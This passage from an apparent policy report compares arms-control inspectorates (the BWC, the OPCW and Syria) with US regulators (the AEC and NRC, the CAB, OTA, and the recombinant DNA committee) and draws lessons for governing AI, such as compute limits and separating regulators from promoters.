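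The lack of inspectors doesn't fully explain why the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet weapons program. A treaty with inspectors probably wouldn't have existed in 1972, because the Soviet Union would have refused to sign it. But a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to keep blaming contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

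### The draft protocol of 2001

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added such a right. By 2001 the draft was about 200 pages long. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited these sites occasionally and investigated suspected breaches.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that further changes could not fix it. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a small hidden laboratory can make a biological weapon and a legitimate plant can clean up before inspectors arrive. It also feared that inspectors would expose American defences against germ attacks and the trade secrets of drug and biotechnology companies, and that the protocol would weaken export controls. Other countries would not go ahead without the United States,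 and the negotiations collapsed.

The argument about detection was strong, but it is hard to combine with the argument about secrets, because visits too superficial to find a weapons programme would not usually reveal much else. They might still reveal something, since an inspector could learn how a company grows a microbe without learning what the microbe is for. The United States also had a more specific reason to dislike declarations. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the government had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. American officials considered this defensive, but they would have been alarmed to find another country doing the same.

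The convention's only permanent staff work in its Implementation Support Unit, which members created in 2006 with three posts and agreed in 2022 to expand to four. The unit organises meetings and collects the annual reports that roughly half the members submit, but it cannot inspect anything.

Members also set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, and compliance and verification are among its seven topics. Its chair put forward the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for adoption in December 2025, but the talks continued into 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress at the August session on a body to review new science, and continuing disagreement over controls on exports of biological materials and equipment. After the August session, only five days of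 negotiation remained before a conference of all members in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on 7 December that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance.

### How chemical inspections work

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy the weapons while inspectors watch. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The convention divides these chemicals into three lists, called schedules (OPCW, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 2025). The inspection figures come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

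| Type of plant | Chemicals involved | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons such as sarin, with little or no peaceful use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients for weapons, with some legitimate uses | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Ingredients for weapons that industry uses in large amounts | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Chemicals not on the lists, at plants that might be able to make weapons materials | 130 |

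Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look, but the ban is much wider. It covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its poisonous effects. Chlorine is on none of the lists because industry uses it so widely, but dropping a cylinder of it on a town is still a breach. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The OPCW's head replied that any such use would fall under the convention, whether the poison came from an animal or a laboratory.

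Routine inspections cover what a country has declared. For undeclared sites, negotiators created the challenge inspection, in which any member can demand a search at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop the search. The IAEA has no comparable power in most countries. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, though. A request would be a public accusation, and if the inspectors found nothing, it would embarrass the accuser and help the accused.

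Governments have preferred less confrontational methods. Britain, for example, asked the OPCW to analyse samples on its own territory after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. It is also unclear how well a challenge inspection would work. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 members had not named the airports or border crossings that inspectors should use. OPCW staff also cannot start an investigation themselves. When people accused the warring sides in Sudan of using chemical weapons, the OPCW's head told members that he had no authority to act on his own initiative.

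### Money, staff and the end of the declared stockpiles

The OPCW has about 500 staff. Its budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). The IAEA spends about five times as much on verification. Inspectors can normally serve only seven years, and the OPCW complains that this makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills. In 2024 members began allowing it to rehire former inspectors. Industry inspections have fallen from 241 a year before the pandemic to 200 in 2025, and India (2025) has urged the organisation to restore the earlier number.

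A worse problem in 2026 showed that a country can weaken an international body without leaving it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported on 23 November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid in full. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December.

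Even so, by July 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that its members had declared, most of them Russian or American. Members have also demolished 74 of the 97 production plants they declared and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. The United States finished destroying its weapons eleven years after the final deadline, largely because old nerve agent is difficult to destroy safely. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

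Inspectors deserve only part of the credit, because the American and Soviet governments already wanted to get rid of much of their stock before the convention existed. Congress ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to reduce its own stock. But inspection let each government see that the other was destroying its weapons, which probably made it easier to give up the last few thousand tons.

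### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria in response, and Russia helped arrange a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention. International teams then removed more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents for destruction, while the country was still in a civil war.

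The inspectors never believed that Syria had declared everything. They held 27 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials, and Syria amended its declaration 20 times. By the time Assad fell in December 2024, the inspectors had raised 26 problems and settled only seven. The attacks continued during this period, and an OPCW team found 20 cases in which chemical weapons were probably or certainly used in Syria, including 14 with chlorine and three with sarin. When investigators identified a culprit, it was usually Assad's forces and sometimes the Islamic State group.

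As with nuclear inspection, the Security Council veto became an obstacle in the dispute over who was responsible for the chemical attacks in Syria. In 2015 the Council created a body to identify the attackers, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. This time, however, the OPCW's member states could get around the veto. In June 2018 they voted to have the OPCW identify the attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights as a member. Neither step stopped Assad, but together they produced an official record of who was responsible, which Russia disputed but had no power to block.

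Inspectors proved that Syria's declaration was false only after the government changed. In May 2026, working with the new authorities, they found more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin (Abdulghany, *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*). Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta (UN Geneva, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria declared 26 locations in 2013, according to the Associated Press (2026), but the OPCW now thinks more than 100 may have been involved.

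Inspections in Syria have remained difficult despite the government's cooperation. In January 2026 inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders, but learned that someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said he did not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israel had bombed some of the sites. Inspectors finally have good access, but they may have to pause their work because the United States has not paid its contributions.

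The OPCW partly succeeded in Syria. It removed a large arsenal that Assad might otherwise have used, and it was right to suspect that more remained. But its inspectors could not search freely until the government that had deceived them fell.

### How much the inspectorate explains

The treaty without inspectors has the better record on use. Chemical weapons have killed many people since 1997, while no government is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1975. CBW Events (2026) similarly notes that biological weapons never became widespread, though many commentators had feared they would. But the biological treaty failed to prevent the enormous Soviet programme, and nobody can be sure that no such programme exists today. The clearest benefit of chemical inspections is that governments know the declared stockpiles are gone and learned early that Syria's account was inconsistent.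 Other causes probably did more than inspections to determine who wanted the weapons and who used them.

One difference between these weapons and AI is their military usefulness. Germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. Chemical weapons do little against soldiers with good protective equipment, but they can terrify civilians and drive unprotected fighters out of tunnels and buildings, which is why Assad wanted them. The major powers gave up both kinds fairly easily because they had better weapons. Governments expect AI to help with intelligence, cyber operations and economic growth, so they would be giving up something they value much more if they agreed to a treaty limiting it.

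Chemical weapons are also harder to hide than biological ones. A chemical arsenal big enough for a war weighs many tons, and its ingredients pass through factories and ports, whereas a biological programme can restart from a few vials. Training a frontier model is more like making chemical weapons, because it needs a large site and a lot of equipment. A finished model is more like a germ, because anyone who obtains one copy can make more.

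The two industries responded very differently. American and European chemical companies helped negotiators design the inspections, and American companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. They had a commercial reason to support it, because members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Drug and biotechnology companies had less to gain and worried about their secrets. AI companies, like drug companies, have valuable secrets that are easy to copy, but some already let government testers examine their models, which is closer to the chemical companies' cooperation. An AI treaty could imitate the trade rule by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that refused to join.

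It is less clear how far biology can be inspected, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and small amounts can matter. But the American position in 2001 was too pessimistic. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could need. This helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. These inspectors had exceptional postwar powers, but they showed that records of ordinary supplies can reveal a secret programme.

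For AI, the equivalent supply is computing power. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model and would limit the amount of computation used in training. They prefer this to testing a model's abilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. AI training resembles chemistry more than biology in this respect, since inspectors would have a quantity to measure. But the amount of computation is a less reliable measure of danger than the amount of sarin. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the limit as better algorithms allow models to achieve the same results with less computation.

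The chemical treaty's lists also need updating. In November 2019, twenty months after the Salisbury attack, members agreed to add the family of nerve agents used there. The delay did little harm, because the general ban already covered those agents. An AI treaty could similarly combine a broad ban on dangerous systems with a computing limit for inspectors to check. But governments would first have to agree on what makes an AI system dangerous, a harder task than defining a poison, which was already well understood when the chemical treaty was written.

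## The US Atomic Energy Commission and the regulator that replaced it

The IAEA and the OPCW know a great deal about the plants they inspect, but they cannot force a government to change anything. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had both the knowledge and the power. It ran the laboratories that developed reactors, and nobody could build or operate a commercial reactor without its permission. But Congress had also told it to help the nuclear industry grow, so many people doubted its judgement about safety. Congress abolished it in 1974. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has faced the opposite complaint, that it made reactors too slow and expensive to build.

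### From state monopoly to private industry

In 1946, while diplomats were still arguing over the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put American atomic energy under the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The act barred companies from using the technology commercially and made weapons the priority. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), by the historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the result a virtual government monopoly.

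Congress reversed course in 1954, mostly for prestige, and passed an act that let companies own reactors. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian reactors first, and one commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race", although the country did not urgently need the electricity. The act also left the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

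The commissioners knew that a bad accident could destroy the industry, so they paid attention to safety, but they also worried that strict rules would scare off investors. In 1955 one of them, Willard Libby, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." Congress was impatient for reactors and could see at once if they weren't being built, whereas the commissioners could usually put off dealing with doubts about safety.

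The two-stage licensing system made it easy for the AEC to put off safety questions and approve designs that nobody fully understood yet. A company first applied for a construction permit, which it could get before it had solved every safety problem, and later for a licence to operate. By then the owner had already spent the money to build the plant, which made refusal much harder.

In 1956, a group led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident that the reactor would be safe there. Before the review was over, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before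 operating the reactor. They refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. In response, Congress established the committee by law, made its reports on licences public and required a hearing on every application.

Congressional staff also considered splitting the AEC in two. They advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people.

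The same 1957 law, the Price-Anderson Act, added $500 million of government insurance per reactor to the $60 million that private insurers would offer. General Electric had said that without such a law it would stop work on a reactor. The insurance protected accident victims but also spared companies the full cost of accidents they caused.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent, but its regulatory staff grew by only 50 percent.

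Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt. Engineers had relied on the thick containment building to hold the radiation in, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the melting core of a larger reactor might break through it. Safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water, and nobody had tested one under realistic conditions.

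In late 1970 AEC researchers in Idaho began testing a small model reactor with an electrically heated core nine inches long. Steam kept about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water from reaching the core, and that water ran out through the break. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But it did not behave as computer programs had predicted, and the AEC relied on such programs to judge real reactors.

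While preparing interim standards, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised it. Walker and Wellock attribute this secrecy to the AEC's fear of delaying licences and losing support for its favourite project, the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC had already moved money from safety research to that project. It issued the standards in June 1971, and the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) noted in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* that every reactor then operating or awaiting a licence could meet them.

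The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, challenged the standards, and the AEC agreed to hold national hearings. These began in January 1972, took up 135 days spread over a year and a half, and revealed how many of the AEC's own experts disagreed with it:

- Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who evaluated safety systems for the AEC, had warned just before the standards appeared that nobody could predict emergency cooling well enough to license reactors on that basis.
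- P. L. Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge National Laboratory named 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. The AEC had cancelled his experiments on overheated fuel soon after they gave troubling results.
- Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that AEC headquarters had censored his laboratory's reports to avoid questions from the public.

Rosen and Haire were both moved to less influential posts, though officials denied that Haire's move was a reprisal. In autumn 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard the cooling question and go ahead with 17 plants. The final rule, in December 1973, was only slightly stricter than the interim one.

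Primack and von Hippel clearly sympathised with the challengers, but the NRC's historians also conclude that the AEC acted hastily to protect public confidence and avoid delays. The AEC may well have been right about the engineering, since larger tests with a nuclear core, which began in 1978, went better than it had assumed in its rules. But it did not know that in 1971, and it had discouraged the people who could have found out. Putting expertise and authority in the same agency did not ensure that decisions followed expert advice, because the officials in charge had reasons to ignore their own experts.

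### The split of 1974

By 1974 the AEC had other troubles. A court had ruled in 1971 that the agency was evading a new law on environmental reviews, and it had abandoned a plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine after local scientists showed the site was unsuitable. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the AEC would now act as a referee. His successor, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of the division developing the breeder reactor. Neither reform removed the conflict between the AEC's duties.

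Congress abolished the AEC with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while a separate energy research agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over reactor development and weapons. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presented the split partly as an answer to critics of the AEC's double role as promoter and regulator of nuclear power. President Nixon also hoped, during the energy crisis, that an agency devoted to licensing would approve plants faster, so the split appealed to people who wanted more reactors as well as those concerned about safety.

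The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and some of its habits. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood the problem and cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation got out, and studies over the next two decades attributed no extra cancers to the accident. A presidential commission criticised the NRC for putting licensing ahead of safety. It found that some senior offices still had the AEC's "promotional philosophy".

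The NRC then became much stricter. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and issued no new operating licences until February 1980. According to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), the NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

### Why reactors became so expensive

The case against the NRC starts with the decline in new reactors. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, according to the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025). Only two of the reactors authorised since then have entered commercial service.

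Costs had also risen greatly. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) compared what utilities expected to pay for 75 reactors with what they paid, in 2006 dollars and excluding interest.

| Construction began | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
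| 1970–71 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |

The reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost twice as much as expected, and utilities finished most of them before the NRC existed. The NRC therefore did not start the cost overruns, though the AEC's rules were also changing. The later reactors were often half built in 1979, when new requirements forced their owners to redo finished work. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, and the second, whose permit dates from 1974, took thirteen.

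Several other causes were at work in the same years:

- **Design.** Companies kept enlarging reactors before they had experience with the previous size, and each plant was different enough that builders learned little from the last one.
- **Demand.** Electricity use had been doubling every ten years or so, but its growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. Utilities cancelled or postponed plants they no longer needed, and orders for new ones stopped in 1978, the year before the accident.
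- **Labour.** Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" expenses such as supervising workers. In recent plants, they found, workers achieved as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.
- **Interest.** Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion to build a plant, in equal instalments at the end of each year. If construction takes six years and interest is 6 percent, it owes $1.16 billion at the end. If construction takes twelve years and interest is 12 percent, it owes $2.01 billion for the same plant.

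These causes overlap, so it is hard to tell how much regulation contributed to the increase. Stricter rules can require more supervision, and a delay costs more when interest rates are high. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found much smaller increases in many other countries, and falling costs in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly. South Korea also has a nuclear regulator, so regulation does not have to cause steep cost increases. Changing the rules during construction probably raises costs more than having strict but stable rules.

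Licensing was also probably not the main cause of the delays and overruns at the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC gave them a combined licence to build and operate in 2012. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost around $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Most of the trouble came after the licence was granted, including an unfinished design, poor workmanship and the bankruptcy of the reactor's manufacturer.

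Even so, the critics are right that regulation can cause harm that nobody blames on the regulator. Utilities that cancelled reactors often burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills people every year. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels.

Some critics found the NRC too strict, and others found it too lenient. In 1994 consultants working for the utilities reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41 percent of the plant employees they surveyed described retribution for refusing NRC requests. Three years later, congressional auditors criticised the NRC for tolerating declining safety at some plants. Both criticisms could be true, since an inspector can be fussy about paperwork and still miss a serious fault. In 2000 the NRC adopted a system that ties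 inspections more closely to risk.

### New instructions since 2024

Longstreth and colleagues describe how, in the early 2000s, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected wave of new reactors. The wave never came, and the NRC shrank again. In 2024, as interest in nuclear power rose again, both parties supported the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to mention the benefits of nuclear energy to society in its mission statement.

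President Trump went much further in May 2025, ordering the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. The new rules must set an 18-month deadline for deciding on a new reactor. They should also balance safety concerns against economic and security benefits, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In June 2025 Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, which weakened the independence Congress had tried to create.

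The NRC has since proposed many changes. The largest proposal, issued on 1 July 2026, is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The first major reactor rule to become final followed in October. It lets companies support their applications with test results from reactors sponsored by the Energy Department or the Department of War, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The NRC must still judge each commercial plant itself, but some of its evidence will now come from the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's job of promoting reactors.

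In November the NRC announced that the advisory committee, whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956, would concentrate on new designs and serious safety questions (statement in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The change is limited, since the Detroit reactor would surely have counted as new, and Longstreth and colleagues had recommended something similar. But they also warned against changing too much at once. More than 25 rules were in progress, and staff and companies would have to learn them just as applications increased. A loss of public trust could also set nuclear power back, as it did in the 1970s. No company has had time to build a reactor under the new rules, so it is too early to know whether they will make reactors cheaper or less safe.

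### What a regulator should be responsible for

The AEC's mission influenced its safety decisions because they often depended on judgement. When the evidence was unclear, its leaders tended to choose the answer that allowed reactor building to continue. A regulator responsible only for preventing accidents has a reason to be too cautious. One solution is to make the regulator consider how delays harm the public, without making it responsible for the industry's growth. The ADVANCE Act is fairly close to this. The 2025 order is closer to the AEC's old position because it combines deadlines with pressure to expand the industry.

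People who want an independent AI regulator cite the AEC, and people who oppose licensing cite the NRC. The AEC's history is a good argument for separating those who test models from those who want their country's AI industry to win. The AEC's own documents and witnesses showed how promotion had affected its decisions, so the evidence is clearer than in the dispute over costs. The same concern applies to CAISI, which has to serve both standards and innovation. But the 1974 separation was possible partly because the AEC already had a large regulatory staff to transfer. A government with only a few AI experts may have the recruiting problem that congressional staff foresaw in 1956.

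The NRC's history is stronger evidence that an AI regulator could delay models than that it would make them unaffordable, because so much of a reactor's cost has nothing to do with licensing. An eighteen-month review is short for a reactor that may operate for sixty years, but an AI model could be obsolete before such a review ended.

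## Three American oversight bodies that were closed

When Congress abolished the AEC, reactors still had to be licensed, so a new agency took over that work. In three other cases, the government also ended much of the work. The Civil Aeronautics Board stopped setting air fares, the Office of Technology Assessment stopped advising Congress, and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee stopped reviewing genetic experiments. Hardly anyone wants the government to set air fares again, but members of Congress have tried several times to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment.

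### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided what American airlines could charge and which cities they could serve. Anderson (1996) explained the board's reasoning to the Senate in *Domestic Aviation*, on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The board had a duty to promote air travel, and it believed people would not fly short distances if they had to pay the full cost. It therefore kept fares low on short routes and high on long ones, so that long-distance passengers subsidised the others. It also kept new airlines from competing with established ones, much as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

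By the late 1970s Congress worried that these controls made busy routes too expensive and airlines inefficient. In their initial votes, the Senate passed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 by 83 to 9 and the House by 363 to 8. The act phased out control of fares and routes, and the board closed in 1985. The FAA continued to regulate safety, and the Department of Transportation took over the board's remaining duties, including an explicit subsidy for flights to small towns.

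GAO later compared fares and service at 112 airports before and after the change.

| Size of community | Fares per passenger mile, 1979–1994, after inflation | Departures since deregulation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Down 9% | Up 50% |
| Medium | Down 11% | Up 57% |
| Large | Down 8% | Up 68% |

Fares rose at 33 of the airports, however, and the steepest increases were mostly in the Southeast and Appalachia, where one or two airlines dominated. In Jackson, Mississippi, Delta carried nearly 90 percent of passengers and fares rose by more than 25 percent. In Reno, Nevada, where three new low-cost airlines carried about 65 percent of passengers, fares fell by about 21 percent. Small communities got more flights, but often in propeller aircraft, as the share of their departures made by jets fell from 66 percent in 1978 to 39 percent in 1995.

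These figures do not show what fares would have been if regulation had continued, because fuel prices and aircraft changed too. A study by the board came closer by comparing 1983 fares with those the board's old formula would have set. GAO reported that airlines were charging less on average, although some travellers to and from small communities paid more.

Flying also became safer. At the small-community airports, accidents fell from 0.47 per 100,000 departures in 1978 to 0.14 in 1994. Deregulation probably contributed little to this, because accident rates had been falling since the 1940s and one or two crashes can change a year's figure. But there is no sign that deregulation made flying more dangerous.

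Competition still needed some government help. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1997) attributed high fares at some airports partly to restrictive leases, which made it hard for new airlines to get gates at important hubs. Congress could address the lease problem without setting fares again.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after disputes over a supersonic airliner and missile defence. Most of the experts who advised Congress on such projects worked for the executive branch, which was often the one proposing them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes one representative who complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies."

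The Office of Technology Assessment studied the likely effects of new technologies and set out policy options without recommending one. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. During the office's last decade, Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, but contractors brought the total to about 200 by the early 1990s. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. Over 23 years it produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

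Even OTA's supporters often found it slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many arrived after Congress had made its decision. It tried to make up for this with briefings, testimony and shorter papers.

Republicans also suspected OTA of bias, partly because Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until January 1995. In 1984 OTA published a sceptical study of President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, although it praised OTA's quality controls in the same paper. Experts from the missile programme disputed the study's accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by OTA's director supported it. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, which makes OTA's doubts look reasonable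 in hindsight but does not prove that its staff were impartial.

In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government, and the main argument against OTA was that it duplicated other organizations' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, admitted that the office had done a good job but thought GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies (a group of private scientific bodies) could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the agencies expected to take over were likely to face cuts themselves. A proposal to cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and move the rest into the Congressional Research Service failed, and OTA closed when Congress stopped funding it.

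Inouye was largely right about what would follow. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but the increase did not last. GAO produced its first technology assessment in 2002 and had published 16 by April 2020, or fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though this comparison exaggerates the difference because OTA's total includes minor papers and GAO also covered technology in its ordinary audits. Congress did not start rebuilding a staff of roughly OTA's size until 2019, 24 years after OTA closed. That year GAO expanded a group of 49 people into a larger science and technology team, with plans for as many as 140.

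By then Congress also had fewer experts of its own, since committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. The National Academy of Public Administration, which reported this decline, advised Congress to strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service and create an office for a science adviser. Thomas (2019) noted in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that this advice was awkward for those who wanted OTA back. One member of the study panel explained that Congress had chosen not to revive OTA for 25 years, so congressional support might not last. The law that created OTA is still in force, and Congress could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

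Nobody can say how much the closure cost, because there is no way to know which laws would have been better with OTA's advice.

### Asilomar and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and to put it into bacteria. They worried about accidentally creating bacteria that made toxins, resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. *Trust in Science* emphasises that nobody could predict how the new combinations would behave. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

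In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that scientists should plan containment as part of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment. The lowest required little more than careful laboratory practice, while the highest required airlocks and sealed cabinets. The guidelines also set levels of biological containment, which required researchers to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory for riskier experiments. NIH prohibited some experiments, such as deliberately copying the genes for powerful toxins.

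Each institution needed a local biosafety committee to oversee its experiments. The guidelines were not regulations, but an institution that received federal money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them in all such research, including privately funded projects. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* says that several bills failed in Congress partly because this arrangement was successful.

The evidence soon became more reassuring. In one experiment, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious than the virus. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how, from the late 1970s, NIH let local committees make more of the decisions, cut duplicate reviews and exempted some types of experiment. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that by 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe and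 the national committee's work was in some ways winding down.

*Scientific slop* (2026) gives a less flattering account, in which molecular biologists at Asilomar wanted to protect their freedom, and competitive pressure ended most restrictions within a decade. Scientists and companies certainly had reasons to want looser rules, but NIH's decision to relax them looks sound whatever the motives, because the feared epidemic never came even afterwards. The rules may even have helped the industry. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local regulation of recombinant DNA around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology to operate there. The area's universities would have attracted companies anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive those companies out.

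In 1989, the national committee began reviewing trials of gene therapy, which puts genes into patients. The committee received more authority after a patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial in 1999. But the field matured, and a panel of the Institute of Medicine later concluded that existing regulators could handle most trials. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* explains that NIH therefore limited the committee to unusual cases in 2016.

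In April 2019 NIH ended the reviews completely (NIH 2019). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had to assess the same trials, and NIH saw too little evidence that gene therapy still needed special oversight. Critics argued in some of the 43 public comments that gene editing had raised new questions, that local committees relied on the national committee's public discussions, and that no other body was as open. NIH also stopped updating its database of gene therapy trials.

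NIH renamed the committee NExTRAC and asked it to advise on new biotechnologies in general. The renamed committee lasted only six years. In May 2025 its members learned by email that NIH was ending it, according to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the government described this as a cost cut. The committee's charter, reproduced in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, put the cost at about $421,000 a year, including staff.

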